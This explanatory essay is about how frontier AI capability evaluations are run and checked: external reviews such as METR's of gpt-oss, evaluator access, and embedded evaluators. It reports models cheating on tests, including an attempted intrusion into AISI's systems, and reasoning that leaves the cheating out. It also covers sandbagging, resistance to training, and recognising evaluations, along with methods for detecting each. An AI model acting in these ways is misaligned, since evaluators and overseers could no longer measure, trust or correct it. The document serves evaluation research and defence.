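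Cheating can be evidence of a dangerous ability. In its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests, which takes some skill at hacking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that faced a task AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. A score of zero on that task would have been correct, but it would have left out the attempt to get into AISI's systems, which was the most important thing the model did.

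### What transcripts don't show

A transcript records only the setup the testers tried. If an agent has no tool for analysing compiled programs, a reader may see it struggle to analyse one but can't see how it would have done with the tool. Mohl and colleagues also point out that a scanner can't find a bug in the scoring code if the transcript contains no trace of it. Testers can address the first problem by testing another setup and the second by inspecting the scoring code.

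The model's visible reasoning may also be incomplete. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote anything before actions that AISI classed as cheating. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, as they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

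Reviewers can partly get around this by judging actions instead of explanations. An internet search for the flag shows up as a tool call, whatever the model writes about it. Judging actions works less well for failures. An agent that stops after three attempts leaves much the same record whether it had no other approach to try or decided the task wasn't worth the effort.

Some agent runs now use 100 million tokens or more per task, so people can't read all of the transcripts and have to rely on AI readers. A reader from the same family as the tested model may make the same mistakes. For example, if both models misinterpret an instruction in the same way, the reader will classify the run as a reasonable attempt at the task. Dubois and colleagues also warn that AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

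Using models from different companies to scan transcripts helps, but they can miss the same flaws. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 together caught 75% of the cases of leaked answers, compared with an expected 83% if their misses were independent. That difference could be due to chance. A more serious problem is that the people who labelled those transcripts could see the scanners' output, and may have overlooked some of the flaws that both scanners missed. If so, the true catch rate is below 75%.

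Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that AI readers only replace one evaluation problem with another, because the readers must be evaluated too. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out thousands of steps correctly, and that reading costs less than running more tests. Mohl and colleagues' later results support this for guessable tasks, but much less for broken tools.

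Reviewers can check an AI reader by having people read a random sample of the runs it passed as clean. They can also use simple counts, which involve no judgement. For example, the length of B4's transcripts showed how often it refused. AISI combines methods like these. It tested its AI monitor against known examples of cheating, treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, and also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes.

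Evaluators can also plant faults. Mohl and colleagues did this while developing their scanners because they had too few natural examples, but they left the planted cases out of their published scores. If a reviewer secretly breaks a tool in 40 runs and the reader catches 32, the reader's sensitivity to that fault is about 80%. If the reader then finds no such fault in 60 other transcripts, the upper bound on the share of runs with the fault is about 6%. Planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones, so the real bound is probably somewhat higher.

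## What does independent review add?

An outside reviewer can help with two problems that arise when a developer plants faults to test its own transcript readers. First, the staff who choose the faults may also have written the prompts, built the scaffold and set the threshold, so they could easily overlook the same problem both when testing the model and when checking the test. Second, their employer may want to release the model soon.

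An outsider can review the method and judge from the developer's records whether the testing was good enough. They can also rerun the developer's tests to check whether the scores match. Most ambitiously, they can elicit the model afresh, with new prompts, a different scaffold and perhaps different tasks, to try to get better performance than the developer did.

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a cyber test with a threshold of 50%. If a rerun gives 41%, the developer probably reported its result honestly and wasn't just unlucky. But if the scaffold discards the model's reasoning after every action, as the one in GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 test did, the same fault will lower the rerun's score too. A reviewer might spot the fault in a description of the scaffold, but could only guess how much it lowers the score. A team that builds its own scaffold and scores 58% has shown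 that the developer underelicited the model, even if nobody yet knows why.

| Error | Method review | Rerun | Fresh elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported or unlucky score | Only with the raw results | Yes | Sometimes |
| Bug in the scaffold or scoring | If the reviewer sees the code or transcripts | Rarely, because the bug is still there | Yes, if the team uses its own software |
| Well-known technique left out | Yes | No | Yes, if the team tries it |
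| Technique the developer never thought of | If the reviewer thinks of it | No | Yes, if the team thinks of it, and the score shows how much it helps |
| Unsuitable tasks or threshold | Yes | No | Only if the team also changes the tasks |

Fresh elicitation can catch the most, but while a higher score proves that there was a gap, a lower one may only mean that the outsiders had less time. Fresh elicitation also requires access to the model, which usually means the developer's cooperation. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its model evaluations and marks those of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developer. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement, which is much easier when the weights are public.

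Reviewing the method takes fewer resources and can happen before the main tests, while the developer can still change them. The best-documented example is the review of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### How outsiders reviewed gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with public weights, so anyone could retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI staff trained the model before release to stop refusing and to get better at biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. The staff imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Goemans and colleagues attribute about the same budget to a moderately resourced state.

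On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model was weaker overall than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in biology or cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

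SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, provided a different set of tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average on four of these. OpenAI's card reports that the model remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth in SecureBio's wider assessment, which included agent exercises and probing by hand. Neither account puts gpt-oss clearly above o3, but o3's advantage on OpenAI's own biology tests mostly disappeared on SecureBio's automated ones. SecureBio's work was a useful check on OpenAI's choice of tasks but a weaker check on the fine-tuning, which OpenAI had done itself.

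METR was one of the outsiders that reviewed the fine-tuning method. METR reports that OpenAI initially gave reviewers:

- an early draft of the paper, with preliminary results from fine-tuning a different model, o4-mini;
- a detailed description of the training data and tasks;
- transcripts of tests of the fine-tuned o4-mini.

The reviewers also met the researchers for what OpenAI describes as a one-hour question-and-answer session. OpenAI then took their recommendations into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. The reviewers therefore had a chance, which most critics don't get, to improve the test before seeing its result.

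METR's review had a narrow scope. METR could recommend better elicitation or additional evaluations only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A new human uplift study, for example, would probably have taken too long. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumed. This excluded, for example, the possibility that a biology company would retrain the model at great expense for its own research and then publish the new weights.

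### What OpenAI changed

METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 of them as high-urgency. It later checked the published paper and counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Category | High-urgency, implemented | All, implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluation | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None recommended | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

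The table adds up to 8 of 17 recommendations. METR also says that OpenAI indicated in its model card that it had incorporated 9 of the 17. The totals in OpenAI's card cover all the outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers labelled high-urgency.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. METR thought it especially important because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If a model passed that test too, it would be much harder to argue that the model was below "High".

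METR therefore wanted OpenAI to fine-tune gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Gpt-oss still fell short of the expert baseline, and this training makes its failure better evidence that it lacks the ability. OpenAI also corrected problems in an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were, and added a similar test with unpublished protocols.

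METR's standard for "implemented" was fairly generous. It had asked for plots showing how biology and cyber scores change with more computation at run time. OpenAI says it added plots for both subjects, but METR counts the request as implemented while citing a plot for only one evaluation. That plot shows that taking a majority vote among several copies of the model didn't improve its score on a biology test.

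Majority voting isn't a very demanding way to elicit an ability. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. Adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win, even though there is about a 97% chance that at least one of ten copies is right. Taking the best of several attempts (best-of-N) could therefore help where voting doesn't, if the attacker can recognise the right answer. One of the high-urgency recommendations OpenAI declined was to use best-of-N scaffolding in all its evaluations. OpenAI had tried it in some tests and expected little benefit from repeating the others with it.

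### The thresholds and the missing comparison

METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so METR considered this recommendation only partially addressed.

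This is a serious gap, because good elicitation can establish how well a model scores but not whether that score is low enough. GPT-6 Astra later fell short of the threshold on what appears to be the same ProtocolQA test, but OpenAI treated it as "High" anyway. Failing the test therefore doesn't rule out "High", and outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gave the test in 2025. METR suggested that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they shared them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that used them.

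METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. Readers therefore can't see what difference METR thought was worth mentioning.

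The review improved the test, and METR's report made public information that OpenAI's own documents left out. But METR reviewed only the method and did not conclude that gpt-oss was below "High", so a developer shouldn't cite this kind of review as though the reviewer had confirmed the result.

### How much access do outsiders need?

METR saw transcripts and details of the training data, but it doesn't report any hands-on access to the fine-tuned model. Other evaluators get to use a model but learn little about how the developer tested it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make such differences easier to describe:

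| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the developer's own tests | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read outputs, possibly including the model's reasoning and a helpful-only version | Brief statements, such as whether the developer's results conflict with theirs | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune it on their own data and see the probability of each token | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Large jumps in capability |
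| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect all its internal workings and design their own training objective | Full reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Fine-tuning is probably the most important addition at AL2 for anyone checking an inability argument. An evaluator at AL1 can improve the prompts and scaffold, but can't test what an attacker could do by retraining the model.

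Token probabilities can also help an evaluator detect abilities that sampling misses. If a model has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly, an evaluator who samples 50 answers has about a 36% chance of never seeing a correct one. Token probabilities show the 2% more or less directly, at least when the answer is short. They work less well for an agent that has to take hundreds of steps, because the evaluator can't list every route to success.

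Charnock and colleagues propose that developers share the full architecture of their scaffolds only at AL3, the most comprehensive level of disclosure. An evaluator at AL1 might therefore know which tools an agent had but not that its scaffold discarded old reasoning. For method reviews, which consist of reading about the setup, AL3 information may be more useful than the ability to query the model.

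Developers have reasons to be careful about how much access they give evaluators. Evaluators can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a leaked fine-tuning dataset could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging what they do. Staff would still have to set up the access and answer evaluators' questions, possibly during the busy weeks before a release.

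The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They match the code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This mapping is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. It fits awkwardly with Appendix 3.2, which requires the developer's own elicitation to be state of the art, because an outsider with only AL1 access could not check that elicitation by fine-tuning the model.

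The code is more specific about time and specifies 20 business days, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week or less. They think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new scaffolds, adapt their tests or rerun the ones that fail. Those steps are the main difference between fresh elicitation and a quick check. More time also has a drawback, since the model may change so much in 20 days that outside evaluators test a different version from the one people will use.

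### What evaluators promise

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. These include technical access sufficient for whatever the evaluator is assessing. SecureBio, which helped to write it, has explained how it applies the standard:

- **Access:** SecureBio asks for a model as close as possible to the planned release, and for a version without safety training or filters. It says in its public report if its access was insufficient.
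- **Conflicts of interest:** It discloses its funding for each assessment and never accepts money that depends on the results.
- **Control:** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
- **Methods:** It reports the scaffolds, tools and settings it used, and how long it had the model.
- **Redaction:** Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

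The promise to report insufficient access is particularly useful for inability arguments. Suppose SecureBio asked for a helpful-only version of a model and didn't get one. If the model scored low, readers who knew this would suspect that refusals had lowered the score, whereas they might otherwise conclude that the model lacked the capability.

SecureBio also keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on tasks it has shared. If a model scored 70% on the shared tasks and 45% on equally difficult private ones, it might have learned some of the answers during training. SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics for its private tests, so that they can't train their models on individual tasks.

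This secrecy makes the scores harder to inflate, but it also makes SecureBio's elicitation harder to check. A developer that sees only a summary can't look through individual runs for a misconfigured tool, even though its engineers may be the most likely to recognise one. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind, and it could let another evaluator inspect the runs without showing them to the developer.

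### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. The risk may also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by querying a model.

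In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

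Talking to a company's engineers could be very useful for checking elicitation, because an evaluator might learn that the official test used a worse scaffold than the one the engineers prefer. An outsider with only model access and limited time would have to find the better scaffold alone.

The companies and evaluators first had to agree on who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, although both had publicly supported editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not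 to approve whole reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, including the one on automated research, which one of the company's capability thresholds covers.

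OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's agreement is one of the best documented. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions it worked under and what it couldn't assess.

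OpenAI chooses which employees may speak freely to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest others. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from these employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

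In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticises the programme's narrow scope and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since ordinary employees don't need approval for each colleague they talk to.

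Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage the informal conversations in which someone might mention a better scaffold.

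The first phase at OpenAI will do little to test the company's inability claims. OpenAI says this phase will concentrate on alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models behave as intended and whether controls catch them if they don't. METR plans to run elicitation experiments, but to bring out bad behaviour rather than to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest parallel to the gpt-oss review, a six-week, on-site review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. A similar review of OpenAI's biology and cyber tests would be valuable.

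### Independence, money, time and skill

Evaluators with the best access often depend most on the company they are evaluating. For example, in August 2026 METR investigated a security incident at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on site. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable".

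METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers can't measure how much that affected the report.

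Commercial firms face a more direct conflict. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits can avoid this conflict by using their own money, but they may then be unable to afford enough staff. Government institutes don't need the companies' money, but they may still depend on the companies for access. The UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

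Independence is also of limited use without skill and time. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has seriously underelicited a model. If it has, a skilled outside team with two months and fine-tuning access might beat the developer's score 60% of the time, while an equally honest and independent team with a week and basic access might do so 10% of the time. If the skilled team fails to beat the score, the chance of serious underelicitation falls to about 29%. If the other team fails, it falls only to about 47%.

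For an inability argument, it therefore seems better to accept some dependence on the developer in exchange for real access, as long as the evaluator can publish the terms. Readers can allow for a disclosed redaction or a missing model version, but they can't recover the result of an experiment that nobody had the access to run. But the developer shouldn't be able to suppress an unfavourable conclusion, because readers would then see only the favourable reviews and not know how many others there were.

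A company could also use several outsiders for different jobs. A firm it pays could rerun the tests, since a rerun leaves less room for judgement. A nonprofit with no commercial ties could review the method, and a specialist team could try to get a higher score from the model.

So far, most independent review is voluntary for companies, at least outside the EU. Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to avoid outside scrutiny when it is inconvenient, but its value for elicitation depends on what the auditors examine. Checking whether a company followed its own written procedures would not have revealed that gpt-oss needed more practice at finding errors in protocols. To find such problems, auditors need to understand the test and be allowed to see how the developer ran it.

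## What if the model deliberately underperforms?

An auditor who understands a test and can see how the developer ran it may still accept a score that is too low, because the model may have underperformed on purpose, or "sandbagged". Records, transcripts and outside reviews mostly show how hard the testers tried. If the model is sandbagging, testers who do every step well and an outside team that repeats their work will both get the same misleading result.

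*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily evaluators could miss deliberate underperformance. In an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute, one team built five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team had 160 person-hours but couldn't retrain the models. It judged only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, so careful reading of its transcripts turned up nothing suspicious.

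### When the low score is the developer's doing

A developer can also cause a low score, for example by leaving some material out of training. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, that model is weaker at hacking and biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. In this case the model isn't deliberately underperforming and the low score is correct, although someone with the weights could add the missing training.

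A developer could instead train a model to fail the tests while keeping the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. It might also happen by accident. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could leave it hidden but intact, or that training a model not to refuse could lead it to give bad answers instead.

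If the developer is cheating, its own evidence about fine-tuning can't be trusted, so an outside team has to do the training. A model that sandbags without the developer's knowledge also misleads the developer, whose staff then have good reason to help detect it.

Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case about misuse alone. That seems right if the model would also underperform for a criminal, but a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test would help the criminal to its full ability.

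### Why fine-tuning should expose a hidden ability

The main argument against sandbagging relies on supervised fine-tuning on examples of the task done well. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The testers have good examples, and the model is able to imitate them.
2. Training on the examples makes similar answers more likely, whatever the model would otherwise have written.
3. The improvement carries over to test questions that weren't among the examples.
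4. The model can't block the training or confine its effects to the examples.
5. So if the model had the ability, its score would rise.
6. The score stays low, so the model probably lacks the ability.

Premise 2 is the most secure. The testers supply the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each successive token of those answers more probable. Because the model doesn't write the answers, it can't undermine the training by writing bad ones.

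Premise 1 fails if the examples are poor or don't suit the model, which is part of defeater D8.2 in the cyber template. This problem is manageable for capture-the-flag exercises, which people solve all the time, but much harder for the inability claims that developers still make, such as that a model can't help design a novel weapon or replace a company's researchers. Few people could write a good example of either task, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task. Taylor and colleagues add that examples written by a different model could disrupt a reasoning model's normal way of working through a problem.

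Premise 3 fails if the model learns the training examples but doesn't generalize from them, or if training doesn't find a good solution. Testers can check for this by measuring the model's score on held-out questions, but if the score doesn't change, they can't easily tell whether the training failed or the model lacks the ability.

Premise 4 fails if a sudden jump in capability lets the model resist the training (D8.3). Goemans and colleagues suggest tracking performance across a family of models, since a smooth trend is some evidence against a jump. This evidence is fairly weak, because a trend in general performance may not reveal a particular skill such as resisting training, and a model that sandbags could make the trend look smoother than it is.

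### Experiments with planted abilities

Researchers can test the argument on models built to hide a known ability. *The Elicitation Game* and a study by Greenblatt and colleagues both use "password-locked" models, which perform like a much weaker model unless they are given a password. The experimenters can use the password to measure the full ability.

Training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on coding and mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had a different password.

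The failures match the defeaters quite well. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, scores stayed below the locked model's real ability, however many it was given. In a task that involved explaining the fault in some code, even good examples left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Training on a subject in which the model wasn't underperforming also did little to unlock the subjects in which it was.

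Taylor and colleagues' exercise revealed the same weakness. After the first round, the second team got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. The table combines that team's findings with results from experiments done after the exercise. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak, the other sandbagger, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Harmless models |
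|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Trying other prompts | Smaller gains than some harmless models | Gain of 8 points | Some gained as much or more |
| Training on one example of the same task | Full recovery | Gain of about 35 points | Gains of 10 points in some cases, and far more at tic-tac-toe |
| Training on a different task | Large gains in most cases | No gain at capture-the-flag | Some gains |
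| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain | No gain |

One example of the right task was therefore enough to recover all the hidden capability in either model. The second team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to train Oak on capture-the-flag tasks, saw no benefit from training it on other tasks, and dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak.

Training also couldn't distinguish a sandbagger from an honest model that had room to improve. Oak gained about 35 points from training, but the password raised its score by only 13, so the training gain greatly overstated the amount of sandbagging. At tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so one example could show a model a complete winning game. These problems make it harder to show that a model is sandbagging, but an inability argument only needs the final score to be close to what the model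 can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing any sandbagging rather than detecting it.

The result for refusal training conflicts with *The Elicitation Game*, in which such training recovered hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier experiments often used training questions much closer to the test. If that explains the conflict, a helpful-only version of a model is weaker protection against sandbagging than it may appear.

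### Reinforcement learning is easier to resist

When nobody can write good examples but someone can recognise a good answer, testers can instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model produces itself. Premise 2 then no longer holds. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden ability this way on two tasks. The method worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

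Their models weren't resisting the training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that did resist it. One answered biology questions using a search tool, in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss. Under reinforcement learning, a version not built to resist improved throughout. The resistant version improved on ordinary questions but got worse on questions marked as part of an evaluation, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

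Supervised fine-tuning undid this within ten training steps, raising accuracy on the marked questions from 80% to 98%. A second resistant model passed about 20% of coding tests when it saw signs of a safety evaluation and about 65% otherwise. Reinforcement learning did not change the lower pass rate, but about 100 steps of supervised training raised it to the model's normal level. The training examples came from a smaller model, but Jang and colleagues had filtered them for quality, which may be why they worked much better than the weak model's examples in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment.

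These results support Clymer and colleagues' preference for human demonstrations over reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning is most useful where good examples don't exist, so some testers may still have to rely on it. Jang and colleagues found that partial credit made resistance harder, so those testers should probably score each part of a task and not just the final result. Other AI models could also easily distinguish the resistant models from models that were actually weak, in some tests from the final answers alone.

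### Editing the model while it runs

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden abilities without training the model at all. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. Le and colleagues compared the average activations when a model was trying with those when it was holding back, and took the difference as a direction, v. They then changed each activation h at a few selected layers:

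h → h − (h · v)v + t*v

The first change removes whatever h contains along the direction v, and the second puts in t*, the value found when the model was trying. They measured success as the share of the gap recovered:

recovery = (score after editing − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

On eleven password-locked models, recovery ranged from 94% to 101%, about the same as with fine-tuning. A figure above 100% means the edited model did slightly better than it did with the password.

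The size of the edit matters a lot. In one small model, the value along v was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the gap, because zero is 29% of the way from −28 to 68 and accuracy stayed low until around 61%. Le and colleagues think this explains why *The Elicitation Game* found that a cruder form of editing didn't work. Their method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two of that study's own models, but only 44% on a third. It failed completely on a model whose capability was hidden with circuit breaking, although fine-tuning had recovered that capability.

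The method needs at least a few pairs of cases in which the model tries in one case and holds back in the other. Experimenters who have the password can easily produce these pairs, but an evaluator testing a real model may not know of any situation in which it is certainly trying. Fine-tuning remains the more practical test because it needs only good answers, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still treats it as a strong method for newer ones to match.

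### What do artificial sandbaggers show about natural ones?

There is a reasonable case that these experiments carry over. Greenblatt and colleagues worried that fine-tuning might unlock their models only because they had used fine-tuning to lock them, so they trained some very small models from scratch with the lock in place. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, though it needed two to four times as much data. Le and colleagues also used rewards, without any password, to train models to fail evaluations. Their editing method also worked on these models, recovering 95% to 101% of the gap.

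Models trained to sandbag follow a fairly simple rule, whereas a model that sandbags naturally might hold back for reasons that depend on its situation in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the hidden task well when given the password, which may have made the skill easier to elicit than it would be in a natural case. Le and colleagues found that each way of causing sandbagging had its own direction, and that a direction learned from one didn't work on another. So a tool tuned on artificial cases could miss natural sandbagging.

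Taylor and colleagues think that real sandbaggers could be harder to deal with, because they might adapt to elicitation attempts. They could also be easier, because a model that has to decide for itself when to fail may need to reason about it in writing that someone can read.

Tests with planted abilities are therefore stronger evidence against an elicitation method than for it. If a method can't recover an ability that experimenters know is there, nobody should rely on it when the ability is only suspected. But success on all eleven of Le and colleagues' models would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 24% at 95% confidence, even if those models were a random sample of all sandbaggers, which they certainly aren't.

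A developer could test its evaluation team by making a copy of the model it wants to release, locking one of the copy's abilities, and giving it to the team mixed in with ordinary copies. If the team's usual work doesn't recover the locked ability, the same work is poor evidence that the released model lacks that ability. METR's 2024 guidelines include a test of this kind, but only as an option.

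### Do frontier models recognise tests and hold back?

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That judgment no longer holds. Jang and colleagues told recent models that they were in training and that showing high ability would lead to shutdown or retraining, and explained how to underperform. Accuracy fell by up to 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and by about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models can clearly sandbag, so anyone who now argues that a model isn't doing so has to argue that it isn't inclined to.

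The evidence on models' inclination to underperform is more reassuring, but not entirely. When Jang and colleagues gave the models little information about their training, the models mostly answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid releasing harmful information. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't resist training spontaneously, but one of their results doesn't fit this well. When 12 models could learn about their training by reading files, an AI judge classed 17.9% of trials as resistance to training even with the least informative files, compared with 23.3% with the fullest. However, the experimenters had put the files there, and many models reasoned about the training without then underperforming.

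A model that deliberately underperforms only on tests has to recognise them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects figures for Claude models. Their internal activations showed signs of recognising a test in about 26% of problems from a software benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

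These percentages come from different tests and measurement methods, so they don't show that one model is more aware than another. Even two measures of the same model can disagree. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found more written awareness in that model than in Opus 4.7, while results from Petri, an automated testing tool, showed less. Anthropic thought the Petri result was wrong.

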